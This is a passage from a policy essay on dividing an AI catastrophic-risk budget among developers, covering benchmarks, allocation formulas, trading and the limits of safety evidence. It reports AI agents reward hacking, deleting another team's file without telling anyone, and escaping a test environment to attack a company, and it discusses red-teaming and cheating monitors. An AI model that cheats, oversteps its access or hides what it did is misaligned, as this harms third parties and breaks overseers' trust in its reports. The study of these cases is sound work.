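AI companies often cannot see how a rival has made its model safe, whereas refrigerator makers can buy the leading refrigerator and take it apart. There are also few AI companies to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025.

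If there are ten developers, the best 10% is one company, so a single mistaken assessment could distort everyone's allowance. If assessors wrongly rated A at 0.5, a benchmark based on the leader would halve. Under yardstick competition, the same mistake would lower B's benchmark only from 2.50 to 2.33, because the average also includes C and D. But an average lets the most dangerous company raise the others' benchmarks. If D's intensity doubled to 8.0, A's benchmark would rise from 2.67 to 4.0, so A could take more risk because D had become worse. Using the median of the other developers would prevent this, since A's benchmark would stay at 2.5.

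Developers also differ widely, unlike the identical firms in Shleifer's basic model. Some keep their models on their own servers while others publish them for anyone to download, and some specialise in coding while others run social networks. Shleifer extends the mechanism to firms with observable differences, and a regulator could do the same by estimating how much each difference normally affects the result. Medicare can do this with thousands of hospitals, but ten AI companies may differ in more than ten ways, which would be too many to estimate separately.

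The alternative is to sort developers into peer groups and compare them only within each group. With three groups, each would have only three or four developers, and some companies might have no peer at all. A regulator would also have to decide which differences deserve an adjustment. It seems fair to adjust for a hospital's older, sicker patients, because the hospital doesn't choose to serve an area with such patients. But developers choose whether to publish their models for download, so using a separate benchmark for open models would excuse any extra risk that choice creates. The EU's separate benchmarks for two methods of making steel have the same weakness.

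There is a better case for grouping developers by capability. A company with a weak model may create little risk without having done any safety work, so comparing it directly with the makers of the strongest models shows little about how careful either has been. Still, a risk point is equally dangerous to the public whether it comes from a careful company with a powerful model or a careless one with a weak model. Peer groups are therefore useful for judging effort, but a poor basis for giving a riskier company a larger share.

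### When companies compare themselves with weaker rivals

AI companies already use relative standards, but some compare themselves with developers that have weaker protections. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of the 13 safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

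Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed such a case and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Meta's test was whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might pass because a rival's model could do the same damage.

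The companies' reasoning makes sense in some cases. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another model, strict safeguards on a second model may add little protection and put its maker at a disadvantage. But Williams and colleagues show that the total risk stays the same only if the attacker knows about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing extra from using both models together. The company must also judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, which is hard because developers struggle to assess their own and keep some safeguards confidential.

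The argument is weaker still for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second company that relaxes its standards exposes more people to the danger. The risk of losing control of a model may also add up across companies. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, and adding a second could roughly double that chance.

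In the running example, suppose A decides that D has already made high risk unavoidable and lets its own intensity rise to D's level of 4.0. A's risk would rise from 40 points to 160. If B and C did the same, the four developers' total would rise from 175 points to 400. Under OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other company, A could still rise to just below 4.0. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

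A relative standard can also work in the opposite direction, by holding newcomers to what others have achieved. In European transport regulation, the principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A regulator that used the best developers as its benchmark would do the same, so the danger of a relative standard comes from the choice of benchmark.

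The problem has persisted since GovAI's study. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. Some made pausing depend on competitors. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

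### What a safety ranking measures

Outside groups have started to publish comparisons that a regulator might want. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark, which covers 20 models, measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task to get a desired result. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

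*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from a low of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to a high of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

A spread this wide suggests that the test detects real differences between models, but ranking developers is harder. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, so Google's rank depends heavily on which model an assessor chooses. The regulator could copy Top Runner and average the scores of a company's models, weighted by how much people use them. If Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, had 90% of the use and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the rest, the average would be about 13.5%. Averaging makes sense for electricity, because an efficient refrigerator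 offsets a wasteful one, but it makes less sense if a company's worst model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

The order among the better models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that interval is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. The order also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It manages this conflict of interest through a written policy.

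Even a perfect measure of cheating would not measure catastrophic risk. A cheating rate gives a deleted file the same weight as a serious security breach, and it doesn't reflect how many agents a company runs. A rate of 1% over a million runs would produce 10,000 incidents, while a rate of 50% over a hundred runs would produce 50. A regulator that treated the cheating rates as measures of risk per run would have to assume that Gemini 3.8 Flash was 78 times as dangerous as GPT-6.2 Astra, which nothing in the test supports.

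Capability widens the gap, because a model that is better at hacking can do more damage each time it cheats. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant. More capable models may also find methods that are harder to detect. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, because the AI monitor it uses to find cheating may miss some instances.

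A high cheating rate is a reason to investigate a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Research that Anthropic published in August found that models that learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways. A low cheating rate is weaker evidence of safety, partly because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the tests, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra also notes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

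The Future of Life Institute takes a broader approach. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing existential catastrophe. They graded against absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A or fail.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Existential safety |
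|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic do well on both the index and Gray Swan's cheating test, and xAI does badly on both. But Google DeepMind comes third in the index even though one of its models had the highest cheating rate. Unlike the test, the index grades what companies do and disclose, and ten of its indicators concern information sharing. It also covers matters such as user privacy, which may be important but have little to do with catastrophe. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. This is acceptable for a public report card but would be hard to defend if a company challenged its allowance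 in court.

The most important result for a risk budget is how badly the leaders did. Anthropic ranked first overall but received a D+ for existential safety. A benchmark based only on the best performer would still make Anthropic the standard for other companies. The grades also show a decline that rankings alone would hide, since a ranking stays the same if every company declines equally. Of the eight companies that the institute had graded in its previous edition, four received lower overall grades this time and one received a higher grade.

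### Adding a minimum standard

The obvious remedy is a minimum standard, a fixed level of safety that a developer must meet however it ranks against others. Congress is already considering rules of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under which a new regulator in the US Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

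On its own, though, a minimum standard gives a company no reason to do better once it has passed. The regulator also has to know what level of safety is both necessary and achievable, and keep updating the standard as technology improves. A relative benchmark works well for updating because it is based on what developers have already achieved. Top Runner's officials, for example, could point to a refrigerator that was already on sale.

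Relative comparisons are also less sensitive to some errors. Suppose assessors underestimate every developer's risk by half. Each developer's share under the yardstick rule stays the same, because every benchmark is wrong by the same proportion. But the regulator would think it had kept the total to 100 points when it was really 200. Ranking developers correctly doesn't fix this, so the regulator needs some estimate of absolute risk to set a meaningful total. It also needs a minimum standard in case even the safest developer is not safe enough.

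A regulator can combine the two rules by using a fixed minimum standard to decide who may operate, and then a relative benchmark to divide the budget among those who qualify. With a minimum standard of 3.0 points per unit, A, B and C would pass, and D would have to improve before it received any allowance. The regulator should then leave D out of the yardstick average, so that a company too dangerous to operate doesn't make the benchmark easier for the others to meet. This would lower A's benchmark from 2.67 to 2.0.

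The regulator could also set a fixed limit on how generous a benchmark may become. If all developers became riskier, or agreed to slow their safety work, the relative benchmark might loosen, but the limit would stay the same. The EU's minimum cut of 6% limited the hot metal benchmark in this way.

The hardest part is choosing the minimum. People who doubt that anyone can measure catastrophic risk will doubt a minimum of 3.0 points as much as a budget of 100. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that relative risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. While it develops better estimates, a regulator could avoid some of the difficulty by requiring specific protections, such as a set level of security against theft or a successful defence against outside testers. Those requirements would exclude plainly careless developers, but they would not prove that the remaining risk fitted within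 the budget.

A minimum standard also has to be strict enough to exclude the leader if necessary. If the right level in the running example were 0.5 points per unit, all four developers would fail, including A. The regulator would then have to leave the budget unused until someone improved, and it would face strong pressure to lower the standard instead.

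## Writing the allocation rule

A developer that passes the minimum standard may operate, but the regulator still has to decide how many risk points to give it. To do that, the regulator needs a measure of activity, a way to combine different dangers, and a performance weight that turns safety evidence into points. It also needs rules on trading, expiry and withdrawal.

### What counts as activity

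Regulators already count the computing power that developers use to train models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training compute is easy to add up across developers, but it leaves out much of what they do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

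Training compute also excludes inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that developers can often get the same ability from less training by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. An ability that needs 10²⁶ training calculations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work per answer. The developer's measured activity would then fall by 99% while the danger stayed the same, so a regulator that assumed an unchanged risk per unit would underestimate the danger by 99%.

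Counting only inference leaves the opposite gap, because it omits research compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

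*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. That sum may be a reasonable guide to one model's capability, but it would be a poor basis for allowances. On a base-10 scale, a company that used 10²⁶ calculations would score 26. If it split into two equal companies, each would score 25.7, and together they would have nearly twice the claim on the budget.

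A regulator could instead count deployments, meaning the models a company has released or the number of people using them. This comes closer to measuring the public's exposure but misses models used only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more freedom, such as permission to launch training runs. They can also change continuously, so there may be no clear moment at which to count a new deployment.

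The least bad unit is probably all the computing power a developer uses, whether for research, customers or its own staff. Using a total avoids having to separate training from inference, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says may get harder as the two converge. The total still misses models that people download and run on their own machines, so the regulator would have to charge for those separately.

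### A formula that rewards energy efficiency

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, sets out an allocation formula for AI, though it rations electrical power:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of calculations a company uses for inference, which a regulator could average over two years. The benchmark is the power needed per calculation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish a company for breaking the rules. Companies could trade allowances or save them for later years. Bornstein and Bedi would leave training uncapped to protect research and give allowances away because they fear companies would otherwise relocate.

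Under this formula, a company that needs half the benchmark power per calculation can double its calculations or sell half its allowances. The paper also models how much computing a company would choose to do. More computing improves performance, with diminishing returns, but each calculation costs money:

calculations without the scheme = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

calculations with the scheme = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

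Here *a* is the cost of a calculation, *b* is the price of the allowance to make it, and *k* describes how quickly the returns diminish. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, the company's computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1. Simulations in the paper suggest that a company with a large enough free allowance could be better off under the scheme than without it.

The size of the free allowance does not appear in the second equation, so the result depends only on the price, and the benchmark affects only who profits. The model also covers only one year. If output is an average of recent use, a company that computes more this year gets more allowances later, which weakens its reason to cut back. Because the allocation formula has no correction factor, total allowances can grow as companies compute more.

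None of this rewards safety. A company could move a dangerous model to more efficient chips and earn the right to run it more often. But the assistance factor is a natural place for a performance weight, and a regulator could set the factor by risk intensity instead of energy source.

### Adding up different hazards

A developer may be good at preventing cyberattacks but bad at preventing biological misuse. The regulator can give it a single allowance only by putting both dangers on a common scale, for instance by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows that experts can rate 24 different risks on one scale of severity. Their estimates were within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. That is close enough to help decide which risks to worry about, but too imprecise for dividing a budget, because the safest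 and most dangerous developers in the running example differ by only a factor of four.

Another weakness of a single total is that it would let a developer offset extra biological risk with better protection against hackers. That trade would be only as sound as the exchange rate between the two kinds of risk.

Setting a separate limit for each type of risk avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. *CENTRY* does this within a single AI system, where the risks from its data, hardware and models must each stay below their own cap. The same approach could work for biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, but it would leave some of the budget unused. Suppose A's 40 points are split into 20 for biological risk and 20 for cyber risk, and each unit of A's activity uses 0.25 biological points and 0.75 cyber points. A would reach the cyber limit at 26.7 units, with 13.3 biological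 points left over. With a single pool of 40 points, A could run 40 units.

Neither method handles interactions between hazards well. A model that is good at hacking may also help someone steal another model that can design pathogens. *CENTRY* folds such effects into the caps through calibration, so somebody has to decide which cap should account for each one. A sensible compromise is to keep one total but set a firm ceiling on each hazard, high enough to bind only when a developer is unusually dangerous in one respect. The rest of the example assumes a single total.

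### Two rules on the same budget

The ETS-style rule, with a benchmark of 1.0, gives every developer one point per unit of past activity. The allowances add up to exactly 100 points, so no correction is necessary. A performance-weighted rule multiplies activity by a weight, here 1 ÷ risk intensity, and then divides the budget in proportion to the result:

share of budget = (activity ÷ intensity) ÷ (the same ratio added up for all developers)

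The ratio is 40 ÷ 1.0, or 40, for A, 20 for B, 8 for C and 2.5 for D. The ratios add up to 70.5, so A gets 40 ÷ 70.5 of the budget, or 56.7 points.

| Developer | Points, ETS-style | Activity permitted | Points, weighted | Activity permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 28.4 | 18.9 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| D | 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100 | 70.5 | 100 | 81.1 |

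The weighted rule permits 15% more activity for the same assessed risk and raises A's share of permitted activity from 57% to 70%. A currently does 40 units, so the extra activity happens only if A grows. If A stayed at 40 and could not sell its spare points, the four developers would do about 64 units in total, fewer than under the ETS-style rule. The regulator would therefore need a way to reallocate unused points.

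Weighting also strengthens the reward for improvement. If C halves its intensity to 1.25, the ETS-style rule lets it double its activity from 8 units to 16. The weighted rule also raises C's allowance from 11.3 points to 20.4, so its activity can grow from 4.5 units to 16.3.

But the weighted formula also strengthens the incentive to waste computing power. If D doubled its measured activity without changing its risk, its apparent intensity would halve, so its ratio would rise fourfold and its allowance would increase from 3.5 to 12.8 points. Basing activity on a period before the rules were announced would remove much of this incentive, but would favour companies that were already large.

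The rules also have to work when the regulator lowers the budget. If it falls to 80 points, a uniform correction to the ETS-style rule cuts every developer's allowance by 20%, to 32, 24, 16 and 8 points. If the regulator exempts the best performer, as the EU does in some circumstances, A keeps its 40 points and the others lose a third of theirs, leaving them with 20, 13.3 and 6.7.

The exemption permits 60.3 units of activity, compared with 56.4 under the uniform cut. It also means A doesn't have to shrink because other developers are dangerous. But the larger the exempt company, the more everyone else has to cut. With a budget of 60 points, B, C and D would keep only a third of their allowances, and at 40 points they would get nothing. A partial exemption, such as half the normal cut, would avoid such a steep drop.

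### How strong to make the weight

A regulator can adjust the strength of the performance weight by raising risk intensity to a power. A power of 0 removes the effect of intensity and gives the ETS-style rule, while a power of 1 gives the weighted rule above. Higher powers favour the safest developer more strongly. The last column of the table is for the case where assessors are wrong about A and its true intensity is 2.0.

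| Power | A's points | Total activity permitted | A's share of activity | Real total risk if A is twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 70.5 | 57% | 140 |
| 1 | 56.7 | 81.1 | 70% | 157 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 88.0 | 79% | 170 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 86% | 179 |

The gains shrink because the regulator soon runs out of points to take from the worst performers. Moving a point from D to A adds 0.75 units of activity, but moving one from B to A adds only 0.33. The first step takes most of its points from C and D. By the third step, more than half come from B, a fairly safe company.

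Each increase in the power also reduces the other three developers' work. Going from a power of 0 to 1 gives A 16.7 more units and takes 6.2 from the others, which is worthwhile unless a unit of their work is worth more than about 2.7 of A's. This break-even value falls to 2.1 for the step from 1 to 2, and to 1.8 for the step from 2 to 3. Society might well value the smaller developers' work that highly if they serve neglected users, keep prices down or offer an alternative if A turns out to be unsafe.

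Any power above 1 therefore looks hard to justify in this example. The second step adds 7 units in total, but it takes a quarter of what B, C and D have left and gives 70% of the risk budget to one company whose assessment may be wrong. Capping any one developer's share protects against that risk and gives up fewer units than dropping the weight. If A could hold no more than 50 points, the weighted rule would still permit 78 units, 3 fewer than without the ceiling.

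Concentration can also increase even if no developer's safety changes. Suppose the regulator bases each year's allowances on the previous year's activity and always hands out the full 100 points. Safer developers can do more in the first year, so in the second year the ETS-style rule turns into the weighted rule, and the weighted rule with a power of 1 produces the results for a power of 3. Keeping the same baseline for several years would prevent this.

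### Steps or a sliding scale

The weight of 1 ÷ intensity is a sliding scale, on which any measured improvement earns a larger allowance. A regulator could instead sort developers into grades, for example with a weight of 2 for those at or below 1.5 points per unit, 1 for those between 1.5 and 3.0, and 0.5 for anyone higher. B, at exactly 1.5, would then receive 36.4 points, but only 22.2 if assessors measured it at 1.51. On the sliding scale, the same change would reduce B's allowance by about a tenth of a point.

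A grade that depends on small differences in measured risk would invite a lawsuit, because nobody can measure AI risk that precisely. Grades also give a company in the middle of a band no reason to improve until the next threshold is within reach. But a sliding scale implies more precision than the evidence supports, and it changes every company's allowance whenever one estimate changes. Grades suit the kind of evidence now available, such as whether outside testers defeated a safeguard.

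A sliding scale also needs a cap, because the weight, 1 ÷ intensity, grows without limit as estimated intensity approaches zero. If A persuaded assessors that its intensity was 0.1, it would get 93% of the budget and be allowed 929 units of activity. A regulator could start with a few grades, smooth the jumps between them, and cap the highest weight until it had reason to trust finer distinctions.

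### Buying and selling points

If developers could trade points, the allocation rule would have less effect on who does the work. Suppose a unit of activity is worth $1 million to every developer. A can do one unit per point, so it would pay up to $1 million for a point. D can do only a quarter of a unit per point, so it would accept anything above $250,000. If D sold its 10 points from the ETS-style rule for $600,000 each, it would earn $6 million instead of the $2.5 million it would get from using them. A would pay that $6 million and be able to do $10 million worth of activity. If A could keep growing on the same terms, it would eventually buy every point, and the total would reach 100 units under either rule, with the allocation affecting only who got paid for the points.

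This makes trade a substitute for a strong performance weight, and in one respect a better one, because bids reflect what each developer's work is worth, which a regulator using a formula would have no way of knowing. If D's work were worth $5 million a unit, D would value a point at $1.25 million and could outbid A.

But trade also rewards the developer whose risk is most underestimated. If assessors rated D at 0.8 instead of 4.0, D could outbid A even when their work was equally valuable, and each point D bought would create five points of real risk. Without trade, D's own allowance limits the damage. Trade would also let the market determine how dominant A becomes, so the ceiling on one developer's share would have to cover points it bought as well as those it received.

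American boats that fish for pollock in the Bering Sea also catch Chinook salmon by accident. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Chinook Salmon Bycatch Management in the Bering Sea Pollock Fishery* (2010) introduced a hard limit on the salmon catch, combined with incentive plans that the boats' owners write themselves. *Application for Incentive Plan Agreement (IPA) Amendment* (Mize, 2024), submitted by the representative of one group of boats, sets out that group's rules. Each boat gets a basic salmon allowance in proportion to its share of the pollock, and fleets may transfer these allowances to one another.

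A fleet can transfer salmon allowance tax-free if it also transfers a matching amount of pollock. A transfer of salmon allowance alone is taxed, so the buyer receives less allowance than the seller gives up. The tax encourages owners to move fishing to cleaner boats instead of moving salmon allowance to dirtier ones. A risk regulator could similarly tax any sale of points to a developer with a higher risk intensity than the seller.

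### How long an allowance lasts and what ends it

The salmon plan also lets fleets save part of their unused allowance as credits. A fleet with an allowance of 1,000 salmon that catches 300 has saved 700. Each credit requires at least 2.29 saved salmon, so the fleet earns about 305 credits. It can use each credit once within the next three years and cannot transfer it. Credits let a fleet exceed its basic allowance, up to a fixed limit. In a normal year, the boats' basic allowances come from a threshold of 3,707 salmon, and with credits the boats may catch up to 4,674. If the group exceeds the threshold twice within six years, the threshold becomes the limit.

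At the same rate, an AI developer that used 30 of its 40 points would earn 4.4 points for later. Because of the discount, saving lowers total risk over time, and the expiry date prevents companies from building up a large reserve. But a developer's saving is an estimate, unlike a fishing boat's salmon count. If assessors later concluded that the developer had created 60 points of risk, it would be holding credits for a saving that never happened. Credits for AI risk should therefore lapse whenever assessors raise the risk estimate behind them.

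It is harder to decide how long the allowances themselves should last. Companies that spend billions on data centres want to know years ahead how much they may do, and the EU gives factories benchmarks that last five years, but AI models change in weeks. A regulator could fix the formula's activity baseline for several years and review its performance weight much more often. California already requires summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

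Some events, such as a serious incident or new permission for a model to run experiments by itself, should also trigger an immediate review. The regulator would have to define those events. Kwon and Casper found that under the EU's AI rules, developers themselves decide whether a model has changed enough to require a new assessment.

Withdrawing an allowance is harder than writing the rule for it, as governments have learned from limiting the number of dolphins that tuna boats kill in the eastern Pacific. The International Dolphin Conservation Program's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026) reports that the fleet had a total limit of 5,000 dolphins in 2025. The program made 4,900 of these available to boats, giving 107 boats full-year limits of 45 each, and kept 100 in reserve for exceptional cases. A boat can get a higher limit during the year only if it carries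 all the required safety equipment and has not exceeded its first limit.

Two drafting flaws undermined these conditions. The ban on extra dolphins applied only to boats that had exceeded their limit before 1 April. One boat exceeded its limit after that date and still got more. The tuna commission IATTC, which serves as the program's secretariat, proposed deleting the deadline in its *Amendment to Annex IV of the AIDCP*. The rules also denied extra dolphins to boats that had committed certain offences in the previous two years. But confirming an offence usually took at least two years, and by then the penalty had little effect, as IATTC acknowledged in its *Amendments to Annex IV of the AIDCP*. A risk regulator could avoid that problem by freezing part of a developer's allowance when it opens an investigation and returning the points if it finds nothing wrong.

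Bornstein and Bedi mention a financial alternative, in which AI companies pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set period. A deposit would immediately give a company something to lose, but if the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is rare, almost every careless developer would get its money back too.

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so the risk from a released model can continue after the allowance that covered its release has expired. Suppose such a model creates 5 points of risk a year and people are likely to use it for four years. If the regulator deducts only 5 points for the year of release, it cannot stop the risk in the other three years by withdrawing the developer's allowance. It would have to deduct all 20 points at the start, or deduct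 5 points for the first year and reserve 5 from each of the developer's next three allowances before the release goes ahead.

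## Checking the safety evidence

The operator of a coal-fired power station can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of coal it burns and the carbon in that coal. Because the station emits carbon dioxide whenever it runs, a regulator can check the figure against fuel deliveries or a sensor in the chimney. A regulator can't check an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, because the year will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe whether the chance that the developer's models cause one is 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

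A regulator therefore has to infer the risk from indirect evidence. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes catastrophic risk as an unobservable quantity that companies estimate from indicators such as test results and the conditions in which a model runs. A good estimate needs validity, meaning that the indicators track the danger, and reliability, meaning that different assessors reach the same answer.

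### What a clean record can prove

The simplest evidence of safety is a record without a catastrophe. Suppose that each system-year, meaning one system operating for one year, carries the same independent chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* system-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below *p*, a developer needs a record so long that a system with risk *p* would produce it only 5% of the time:

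(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It also works in reverse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the example of a robot that completes 50 trials without failing but could still have a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

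Demonstrating a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the whole budget in the running example, would therefore take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. Demonstrating a risk of a single risk point would take 3 million. Running 30,000 copies of a model for one year would not substitute, because copies that share the same flaws and face the same attackers are not independent trials. The developer would also probably have replaced the model before the year ended.

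Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trials it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that an AI system fails less than 5% of the time. It takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 132 with three.

Driverless cars show how much evidence this takes, even for events that happen every day. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

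Engineers had already met this problem in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

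Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how testing should affect an observer's beliefs about a program's reliability. An observer who starts with no view and watches the program run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours. To believe after the same test that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, the observer must have been almost that confident before the test began.

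*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about an autonomous car except its mileage, since nobody would build one without taking many precautions first. The post still accepts that strong claims are hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. An AI regulator would have to get most of that earlier confidence from evidence other than the absence of a catastrophe.

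### What can stand in for a catastrophe

Capability tests check whether a model could cause a particular harm. If a model keeps failing at a necessary step in making a weapon, even when testers try hard to help it succeed, its developer can argue that the model cannot currently cause a catastrophe this way. How far this argument holds depends on how people would use the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) divides a dangerous task into a sequence of milestones and tests each one separately from a prepared starting point.

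Suppose the task has four milestones and an agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sent the agent back to the beginning, these results would show with 97.5% confidence that the agent had at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent kept its progress after a failure, the same results would support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

A simple calculation shows why the difference is so large. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of success on each of 100 attempts and needs four successes to finish. If failures erase its progress, the four successes must come in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, they can come at any time, and the chance is about 1.8%. Both calculations assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points. The tests do not check this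 assumption.

Capability tests also stop being informative once models do well on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 classified a result on automated influence campaigns as inconclusive. Scores appeared to have reached the test's ceiling, and the test measured the model's effect on simulated people.

When a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards. In red-teaming, testers try to get past these safeguards. A failed attack shows that the testers could not do so with the skill and time they had. Kasirzadeh points out that real attackers may be more inventive, and that requests in real use may differ from those in the tests.

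Checking a safeguard also means confirming that it is switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mythos Preview was available for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, a problem that no test of the filters themselves would have revealed. Anthropic fixed the problem the day it found out, and nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

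Developers often use several safeguards together, but multiplying their failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the safeguards fail independently. If two filters each miss 1 attack in 100 and fail independently, 1 attack in 10,000 will get past both. If the same attacks defeat both filters, the combined rate stays at 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

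Testers can also estimate the chance of failures they have not yet discovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds on a similar statistical problem, estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. The tester runs an AI system on realistic tasks and records each new kind of failure. After every run, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. The tester can check this limit after every run and stop when it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee.

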